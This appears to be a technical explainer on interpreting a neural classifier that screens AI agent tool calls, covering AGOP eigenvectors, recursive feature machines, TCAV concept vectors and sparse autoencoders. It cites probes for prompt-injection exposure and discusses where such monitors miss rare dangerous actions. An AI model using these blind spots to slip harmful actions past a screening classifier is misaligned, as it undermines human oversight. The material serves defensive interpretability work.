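| Gradient at (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |
| Average squared rate along the first coordinate | 2.5 | 8 |
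| Average squared rate along the second coordinate | 6.5 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues | 8.53 and 0.47 | 8.53 and 0.47 |
| Top eigenvector | (0.50, 0.86) | (0.97, 0.26) |

The second coordinate seems more important before the axes are rotated, and the first seems more important afterward. The rotation changes the top eigenvector's components but not the direction they represent.

Eigenvectors can also serve as axes for explaining a single prediction. At (2, 1), the local weights and values give a contribution of 5.79 along the top eigenvector and −0.79 along the other. These add up to 5, as before, but the split doesn't depend on which axes the encoder uses. It still depends on scale, so standardising each coordinate before training the head will generally change the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

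### What the average leaves out

For a head with one hidden layer, each gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the active units. With 128 units, at most 128 of the 384 eigenvalues can be above zero. The number of eigenvalues above zero also can't exceed the number of activation regions that contain embeddings, because all embeddings in a region share one gradient.

Squaring the rates prevents opposite effects from cancelling, but it discards their signs. For example, the gradients (1, 3) and (−1, −3) have the same outer product. A direction that always raises the margin can therefore have the same eigenvalue as one that raises it for half the calls and lowers it for the rest. Listing the signed rate for each call would show the difference.

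Averaging can also hide rare effects. Suppose the margin changes at a rate of 3 along some direction, but only for the 1% of calls that delete files. That direction's average squared rate is 0.09, while a direction with a rate of 1 for every call has an average of 1. A developer could compute a separate matrix for each tool, so that common calls don't hide effects in rare ones.

The eigenvectors are always perpendicular, so they may not match the features a head uses, which can lie at other angles to each other. Suppose half the gradients point along a threat direction and half along a deletion direction 60 degrees away, all with length 1. The top eigenvector lies midway between the two directions, with an eigenvalue of 0.75. The second points along the difference between them, with an eigenvalue of 0.25. Neither eigenvector matches the threat direction or the deletion direction. If the two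 features were perpendicular, both eigenvalues would be 0.5, and only the plane containing the features would be well defined, because any pair of perpendicular axes in it would fit equally well.

A head may also be sensitive to a direction along which real embeddings hardly vary, such as one unused in the training embeddings. A developer should therefore check how much the embeddings of real calls vary along an eigenvector before naming it.

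Researchers usually name a direction by reading the calls at its two ends. If threats are at one end and weather requests at the other, the direction might represent hostility or messaging. New calls that involve only one of these, such as a friendly message, can help decide between them.

### Recursive feature machines

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduces the recursive feature machine (RFM), a learning algorithm built around the AGOP. The RFM repeatedly fits a kernel machine, which scores a new vector by its similarity to the training vectors, and uses the AGOP of each fitted machine to set how much each direction counts in the next fit.

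Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply RFMs to the internal states of language models. They first compute a distance $r$ between two vectors $x$ and $z$, then turn it into a similarity:

$$r^2 = (x-z)^\top M\,(x-z), \qquad K_M(x, z) = e^{-r/L}$$

Here $L$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ controls how much each direction counts. The algorithm then works as follows:

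1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Compute the matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of training vectors, and solve $\alpha = (K + \mu I)^{-1} y$, where $y$ holds the labels and $\mu$ limits overfitting. The predictor is $f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_M(z, x_i)$.
3. Compute the gradient of $f$ at every training vector and replace $M$ with the resulting AGOP.
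4. Return to step 2. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds for most of their tasks, then used the top eigenvectors of $M$ as features.

If $M$ were the toy classifier's matrix, a step of length 1 would count as a distance of 2.92 along the top eigenvector and 0.68 along the other. The next predictor would therefore distinguish vectors mainly by their position along the top eigenvector.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler version with a linear predictor, assuming that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly the directions that matter, and later updates change only their weights. With $n$ examples of $d$ coordinates, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many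 examples. For 384 coordinates and 123 actions, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 1.8, so the result offers little assurance. Text embeddings also violate the assumption because their coordinates are correlated.

An RFM is a separate classifier from the MLP, so its eigenvectors explain the MLP's predictions only if both models rely on the same directions. Someone who has the MLP's weights can compute the MLP's AGOP without training an RFM.

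### First-layer weights as a shortcut

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also propose that training an MLP makes its weights reflect its AGOP. They call this the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). For the first layer, it states that

$$W_1^\top W_1 \propto G$$

If this holds, we can use the weights alone to find the directions the network is most sensitive to. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the two matrices in networks that classified photographs of faces. The correlations between their entries were 0.993 for beard stubble, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiling and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. They then trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found median correlations above 0.85.

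The proposal is about the effect of training, and it doesn't follow from the algebra of the network. In the toy classifier, the hidden units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so $W_1^\top W_1$ is twice the identity matrix and gives equal weight to all directions. The toy classifier's AGOP gives much more weight to one direction. The matrices differ because the network is untrained and because $W_1$ doesn't include the output weights.

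The proofs cover special training schemes, such as training one layer that starts at zero. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices. An action classifier's head usually starts from larger random weights, which may still dominate if it trains for only two passes over 123 actions. Computing the AGOP directly avoids this uncertainty and takes little compute.

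The same paper provides direct evidence that an AGOP can reveal an MLP's shortcuts. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but the diagonal of its AGOP highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with one person's, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The result was easy to interpret because each diagonal entry corresponded to one pixel.

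### How well the directions detect concepts

If RFM directions represent real concepts, they should help detect those concepts in new text. Beaglehole and colleagues tested this on benchmarks for hallucination, toxicity, truthfulness and harmful requests. They trained a probe on the internal states at each layer of three language models, then either used the best layer or combined all the layers.

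AgentHarm, the benchmark closest to action screening, tests whether a request would be harmful for an AI agent to carry out. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful requests caught, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Probe on AgentHarm | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best layer | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.736 |
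| Linear regression, best layer | 0.783 | 0.669 | 0.684 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.564 | 0.731 | 0.736 |
| RFM at every layer, combined by linear regression | 0.815 | 0.847 | 0.788 |
| Linear regression at every layer, combined by linear regression | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.725 |

GPT-4o, a larger model that received the requests as ordinary questions, scored 0.127. The RFM's advantage over linear probes varied by task. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of toxic messages, linear regression at the best layer beat the RFM in all three models. On the truthfulness benchmark with Llama-3.3-70B, the RFM scored 0.909 and linear regression 0.907.

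*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes that detect whether an agent has encountered malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. On held-out data, linear probes at four layers had areas under the ROC curve between 0.948 and 0.972, with a mean of 0.964. MLP probes ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. All the probes used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may not have suited the MLPs. Still, the result gives no sign that this task needed a nonlinear classifier.

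High detection accuracy doesn't prove that a direction is special. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) reduced each internal state to its position along a single direction and trained a linear detector on that number. Averaged over 11 tasks and all layers, RFM directions gave accuracies of 93% to 97%, depending on the language model, while random directions gave 66% to 68%.

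When Hsu and colleagues used the best layer for each task, however, random directions reached 85% to 96%, and even the first coordinate alone reached 87% to 92%. A developer who tries many layers and reports the best one could therefore get an impressive result from a meaningless direction. A fairer comparison would also select the best layer for the random directions.

### Learning a direction for "deletes data"

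A developer who already has a concept in mind can use the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018), which represents the concept by a concept activation vector learned from examples with and without it. The concept doesn't have to be one of the classifier's labels. For example, Kim and colleagues asked how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters to a classifier that recognises doctors.

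For "deletes data", a developer could collect calls that delete files, drop database tables or empty mailboxes. The contrasting examples should use the same tools without deleting anything, for instance by reading the files or listing the messages. The developer embeds both groups and trains a linear classifier to separate them. Its weight vector, rescaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v_C$, which points towards the deletion side of the boundary.

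Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then measures how the action classifier responds to this direction. For a call with embedding $x$, the margin of "harmful" over "safe" changes along $v_C$ at the rate

$$S_C(x) = v_C \cdot \nabla m(x)$$

The TCAV score is the share of calls labelled "harmful" for which this rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_C = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_{\text{harmful}} : S_C(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_{\text{harmful}}|}$$

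If the classifier blocks 40 calls and the rate is positive for 34 of them, the score is 0.85. The original method uses the gradient of the label's logit, but using the margin instead makes the comparison with "safe" explicit.

### Comparing with random concepts

Even a random vector can get a high score. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every input, so any concept vector that isn't exactly perpendicular to it scores either 0 or 1, and a random vector scores 1 about half the time. In a ReLU head, the gradient is the same for all inputs in one activation region, so a head with a few large regions would behave similarly.

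The usual safeguard is to train many concept vectors, each with a different random set of contrasting examples, and to train others on two random groups. A two-sided t-test then compares the scores. Suppose 20 deletion vectors average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 20 random ones average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{\sqrt{0.10^2/20 + 0.30^2/20}} \approx 4.7$$

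A gap this large would be very unlikely if the deletion vectors were no different from random ones. But the test can't detect a fault that all the deletion vectors share. If every deletion example uses the file tool and the contrasting examples don't, that difference alone could produce a significant score.

The TCAV score counts only signs, so a tiny positive rate counts as much as a large one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the rates instead. For the toy classifier and a concept vector of (0.8, −0.6), the rate is −1.0 at (2, 1) and 0.4 at (1, 2). The TCAV score is 0.5, which looks like no effect, and the average rate is −0.3. You can't tell from either number that the concept lowers the margin at (2, 1) and raises it at (1, 2). The same pattern could occur in real calls if deletion made file operations look more harmful but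 messages look less harmful. Separate scores for each tool would then be more informative.

### What the concept vector contains

Concepts that often occur together can end up in the same vector. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive TCAV score may come from this, and recommends checking whether the angles between the vectors of related concepts are as expected. In its example, from images of skin lesions, the vectors for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should point in roughly opposite directions. For an action classifier, a developer could train another vector for "uses the file tool". If it nearly coincides with the "deletes data" vector, the TCAV score can't show which of the two concepts the classifier responds to.

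The linear classifier may also use some coordinates only to cancel noise, so moving an embedding along the classifier's weights may not resemble making the call more destructive. Beaglehole and colleagues give a related example of two classes where the direction that best separates them is very different from the direction that would turn one into the other.

When the vector comes from a language model's internal states, the choice of token matters too. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) learned vectors for 512 concepts, such as moods and fears. They added each vector to the model's internal states and checked whether its answers expressed the concept. Taking the vectors from one fixed token near the end of the prompt worked for 49.3% of concepts. Choosing the token at each layer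 by how strongly it attended to the words that introduced the concept raised this to 78.2%. A weak result may therefore mean the developer looked at the wrong token. Sentence encoders that average over all tokens avoid this choice.

### Whether the concept was present

A positive rate means that adding more of the concept would raise the margin, whether or not the concept was present in the blocked call. A threatening message and a command to drop a table could fall in the same activation region and have exactly the same rate for "deletes data", even though the message deletes nothing.

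To estimate the concept's contribution within one region, the developer must also measure how far the call lies along the concept vector from a baseline $x'$:

$$\text{contribution} = S_C(x) \times \big(v_C \cdot (x - x')\big)$$

Suppose the TCAV rate is 1.2 for both calls and the baseline is the average safe call. If the command is 0.5 further along the deletion vector than the baseline, deletion adds 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 to its margin. If the threatening message is exactly as far along the vector as the baseline, deletion adds nothing to its margin, even though its rate is the same.

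## Splitting the embedding into sparse features

To build a concept vector for "deletes data", a developer must already suspect that data deletion matters. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that avoids this requirement by learning a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled embeddings. It rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few of those directions. If the directions match ideas such as threats or file deletion, a developer can divide the logit margin among those ideas. Researchers disagree about how often the directions match anything the encoder or classifier uses.

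### How the autoencoder works

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained some of the first SAEs for text embeddings. With $x$ for the embedding and $f$ for the list of feature activations, their design computes

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first formula is the SAE's encoder, which is separate from the text encoder that produced $x$. It computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second formula is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_d$) by that feature's activation, then sums the results and adds a constant vector. The total, $\hat{x}$, should be close to the original embedding.

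Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, plus a smaller term that brings back features that have stopped activating. Older SAEs use ReLU instead of the top-k rule and add a penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ to the loss. The penalty keeps most activations at zero, but it also makes the others too small.

For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, O'Neill and colleagues mainly used dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 features, with 16 to 64 active at a time. The same ratios would give 768 to 2,304 features for an embedding of 384 numbers. A dictionary with more features than the embedding has numbers suits an encoder that stores features in superposition. Training an SAE needs no labels, so a developer with only 123 labelled actions could train one on any number of unlabelled tool calls.

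### How features get their names

Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't label it. O'Neill and colleagues used two language models to label features from their work with 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. GPT-4o read the five abstracts that activated a feature most strongly, along with random abstracts that didn't activate it, and proposed a label. GPT-4o-mini then read the label and six more abstracts, three of which activated the feature, and rated its confidence that each abstract would activate it. The median correlation between these ratings and whether the abstracts did activate the feature was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the SAE, and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy.

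A high correlation means that the label predicts when the feature is active. A broad feature can still get a narrow name if the texts that activate it most strongly happen to be alike. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature that responded to mathematical transforms and also to a question about Autobots, robots from the Transformers franchise. Their larger SAE had a separate feature for the franchise. If a classifier relied on the mixed feature, a label that mentioned only mathematics would give the wrong reason for some of the classifier's predictions.

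### Dividing the margin among features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write a vector as the SAE's approximation plus whatever the approximation misses:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is the decoder's constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. In a ReLU head, the margin within one activation region is $m(x) = g \cdot x + c$, where $g$ is the gradient. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

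$$m(x) = \sum_i f_i\,(v_i \cdot g) \;+\; \varepsilon \cdot g \;+\; (b \cdot g + c)$$

A feature's contribution is therefore its activation times the rate at which the margin changes along its direction. An inactive feature contributes nothing, so data deletion contributes to the margin for a threatening message only if the deletion feature is active. A developer who standardised the embeddings before training the SAE, as O'Neill and colleagues did, must first convert the directions and the error back to the head's scale.

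The result depends on the dictionary. At the point (2, 1), the toy classifier has a gradient of (1, 3), a constant of −2 and a margin of 3. Two dictionaries can rebuild this point exactly:

| Dictionary | Sum that gives (2, 1) | Contributions | Fall in margin if the feature is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) | 2 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 1(1, 1) + 1(1, 0) | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |

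Both pairs of contributions add up to 5. The direction (1, 0) is in both dictionaries but gets a different score in each, because its activation depends on the other directions in that dictionary.

The dictionary an SAE learns depends on the other embeddings it is trained on. The point (3, 3) needs two features from the first dictionary but only one from the second, because it equals 3(1, 1). If many texts had embeddings like that, training for sparsity would favour the second dictionary. The classifier doesn't affect which dictionary the SAE learns, so two heads with different rules would get the same features if they used the same embeddings.

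The error term also needs reporting. Suppose an SAE rebuilds (2, 1) as 1.9(1, 0) + 0.8(0, 1). The error is (0.1, 0.2), which has only 1% of the embedding's squared length but contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.7 to the margin of 5, or 14%. In the language model that Marks and colleagues studied, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. They include the error as an extra item in the explanation, so that effects the SAE's features don't capture remain visible.

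An SAE can explain nearly all of the variance in its input and still miss much of the variance outside the dominant direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the internal states of Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction holds 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

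Removing a feature, like removing a coordinate, can move the embedding into another activation region. This is why the first row of the table shows a contribution of 2 but a fall of 3. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients to reduce such errors. They found that the simple gradient version was accurate for most parts of their model but underestimated effects in the early layers.

Changes made before the SAE's encoder, such as replacing a word, can alter which features make the top $k$. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that removing one feature in one layer of a language model changed the next layer's selection of features in 74% to 89% of cases. Gradients are calculated with the selection held fixed, so they can be misleading when used to trace a feature back through earlier layers.

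### Active features and influential features

Many tools rank features by how often they are active when the classifier predicts a given label. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents one such tool, SAEfarer. It explains an existing BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. For each token, the SAE turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features, eight of which are active.

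For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and compares their true and predicted labels. A user can, for instance, find the features whose articles the model most often labels "business" when they are about science. One feature that responds to match statistics accompanied correct "sports" labels. Five PhD students who tried the tool for half an hour liked the rankings, but some doubted the quality of the SAE because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behaviour with new text.

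A feature can rank high in SAEfarer just because it is associated with the label, even if it has no effect on the label. The same is true of conditional Shapley values. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that no statistic computed only from observed activations and outputs can determine the effect of moving a vector in a direction along which the observed vectors don't vary. Agent Action Guard's training embeddings leave at least 261 dimensions unused, so this result applies to movement along those dimensions.

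Guo and colleagues also compared predictions with real interventions in four combinations of language model and SAE. They removed single features and recorded whether the model's score for the correct answer rose or fell. Among removals that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for a linear fit between feature activity and output.

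In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first by association barely changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't add to the evidence. For an MLP head, the gradient takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to rank features by activity instead.

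### Explaining a classifier or replacing its input

O'Neill and colleagues used their features to adjust searches, for example by strengthening one topic in a query's embedding, rather than to explain a classifier. Later studies applied SAEs to text classifiers, either to explain an existing classifier or to supply the inputs to a new one.

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) explains an existing classifier with ClassifSAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the vector that a language model uses to classify a sentence. A second, small classifier learns to copy the language model's predicted labels from a subset of the SAE's features, which encourages the SAE to put label-related information in that subset. Another term in the loss penalises features active in more than 10% of the sentences.

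Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE on seven language models and four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets, extracting 20 concepts each time. They put the rebuilt vectors back into the original model and counted how many labels stayed the same. Then they removed one concept at a time from the sentences that activated it and counted how many labels changed. The table compares ClassifSAE with a plain SAE and with HI-Concept, a method that trains its concepts to have large effects. Coherence measures the similarity in meaning between sentences that activate the same concept, relative to typical pairs of sentences in the dataset.

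| Model and method | Labels kept after rebuilding | Labels changed by removing one concept | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| BERT, ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 |
| BERT, HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, plain SAE | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| Llama 8B, ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B, HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 |

The BERT results are the most relevant to an MLP head, because the concepts come from the layer just before BERT's classification head. On BERT, ClassifSAE's concepts were easier to describe than HI-Concept's but had about a third of the effect. Removing any single ClassifSAE concept left about 90% of BERT's labels unchanged, so one readable concept rarely decided the label alone. The method needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 sentences, but they don't need human labels because it copies the classifier's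 predictions.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so it could learn either one. To repair it, a person reviewed the most influential SAE features and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that feature attributions can expose a shortcut, although it comes from a single task.

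In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) replace the classifier's input with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They fine-tune Gemma-2-2b, a language model, to detect AI-written text. SAEs at four of its layers produce the features, and a language model writes a description of each one. A second round of prompts tests how well each description predicts the feature's activity in 50 documents. They discard features that score below 0.7 and train a logistic regression on the rest. Each prediction is then a sum of weights times activations, and the explanation lists the features with the largest terms.

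The table gives the area under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100, for text from the training sources and for two collections from elsewhere.

| Detector | Training sources | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar features | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Described SAE features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
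| Described SAE features of the original Gemma | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The last detector did best on new sources, but it does not use the fine-tuned Gemma, so its explanations cannot show why that model flags a text. The third detector uses the fine-tuned model's internal states and shares its weakness on the COLING test set, but its logistic regression may weigh those states differently from the model's own head.

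The main comparison also has no linear classifier trained directly on the original Gemma's internal states. The good results on new sources may therefore come from avoiding fine-tuning, and the SAE may add only readability.

### Comparisons with simple classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) includes the missing comparison for 113 other tasks. These are yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. All the classifiers used the internal state of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. One group received this vector directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs. The SAE classifiers used sparse probing, which means they were trained on only a few SAE features, in this case the 16 or 128 whose average activations differed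 most between the two classes.

The test imitates a developer who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, the developer would choose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average score on the test data. It also brought no overall improvement when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. Plain logistic regression also did better in a separate comparison with wrong labels in the training data.

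On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression. The feature descriptions helped explain one failure. A classifier for the phrase "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised its area under the ROC curve on the changed texts by 0.024.

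These results suggest that replacing an MLP's input with SAE features is unlikely to improve accuracy. They are weaker evidence against using an SAE to explain an existing MLP, because the MLP would keep the original embedding and lose no accuracy. Still, if language models really used SAE features as their units, one might expect those features to help most when data are scarce, and they didn't.

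### Dictionaries that are partly random

A feature can have a convincing description even if its direction is mostly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs and restricted ones on the internal states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one restricted version, and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but their cosine similarity with their starting directions had to stay at or above 0.8. The table compares the ordinary SAEs with the restricted ones.

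| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, or how well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing, or changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version produced the closest matches on reconstruction and editing, but it is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change during training. With completely fixed directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but a high score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

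The tests are also imprecise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated them on the same SAE with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one feature, the scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different, which is more than the gap in the table. Two other common tests, both derived from work by Marks and colleagues, gave some SAEs lower scores the longer they trained.

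Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the top-k design recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones. An SAE for tool calls could fail the same way, with clear features for common tools and none for a rare but dangerous action. That action's contribution to the margin would then end up in the error term or in other features.

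Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. A developer could borrow their method by explaining the classifier's predictions a second time with a partly random SAE. If the new explanations seem as convincing as the original ones, the readable feature names in the originals are little evidence that those explanations are correct.

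### Features that change with the training seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

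Unstable features, which rarely reappear when another SAE is trained, seem to matter less on average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. A feature reappeared if it had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in another SAE. The average feature reappeared about 75% of the time, but most features came back in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

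Individually unstable features also tended to span the same region of the space in every run. The SAEs had apparently learned different axes within a shared region, much as several dictionaries can describe the toy classifier's plane. A developer could sum the contributions within such a region to get a more stable score, but would then have to name the whole region.

Delisle and Tan found an exception among the features with the largest effects on predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. The cause was again the direction that held nearly all the variance. Each SAE rebuilt it from a different group of features, whose other components cancelled out. Removing one of these features broke the cancellation and damaged the model's predictions, which made the feature seem important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and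 added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. A developer can check whether one direction dominates the embeddings before trusting a ranking of features.

The most encouraging evidence comes from text embeddings. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on Gemini and Nemotron embeddings of about 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Different collections shared at most 15%, and typically about 1%, of their principal components, which are the directions along which the embeddings vary most.

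Peng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect stability. Suppose one dictionary rebuilds every embedding exactly with at most $K$ active features, and the texts cover all combinations of features well enough. Under some technical conditions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer active features. Any exact dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least $2K$ features. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real SAEs, because they leave some error. However, a second result shows that dictionaries that are too small should still recover the most common features.

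Two SAEs can learn matching directions and still give different attributions. These studies usually count two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. The toy classifier's two dictionaries match completely by this standard, because both contain (1, 0) and the cosine between (0, 1) and (1, 1) is 0.71. Yet the contributions are 2 and 3 with one dictionary, and 1 and 4 with the other. A cosine of 0.7 is far harder to reach by chance in 384 dimensions than in two, but the contributions of matching directions can still differ. Training several SAEs and comparing their explanations of the same blocked calls would directly measure how much the attributions vary.

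### Limiting false discoveries

With thousands of features, some will be associated with a label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such false discoveries with knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones but add no information about the label. The procedure fits a single logistic regression to all the real features and their knockoffs, then compares the size of each real weight $\beta_j$ with that of its knockoff $\tilde\beta_j$:

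$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For a feature that says nothing extra about the label, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $q$, the procedure selects features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

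$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this procedure to 4,096 film-review sentences and the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M. With $q$ = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and the procedure selected 129 features as informative about whether a sentence was positive. The formula implies that at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or below.

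The method limits false discoveries but not the number of real features it misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. The limit on false discoveries is also guaranteed only if the knockoffs accurately imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generates them from a normal distribution, which is a poor model for SAE activations because they are often exactly zero.

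A developer studying an MLP head would use its predicted labels instead of the true ones. The selected features would be associated with the predictions but might not affect them. When $q$ is 0.1, the formula requires at least ten selected features because the numerator is never less than 1. If a head relied on only three features, the procedure would either select nothing or include at least seven others.

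### A source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have done badly where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, as in the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. When the concept is known, one can train a classifier for it directly. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. In one study they discuss, SAE features suggested that headlines expressing surprise get more engagement.

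*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares the features of different chatbots' answers and finds that Grok-4 asked for or offered clarification of ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. The SAE also revealed larger differences between collections of text than a language model found by reading them, and cost between an eighth and a half as much.

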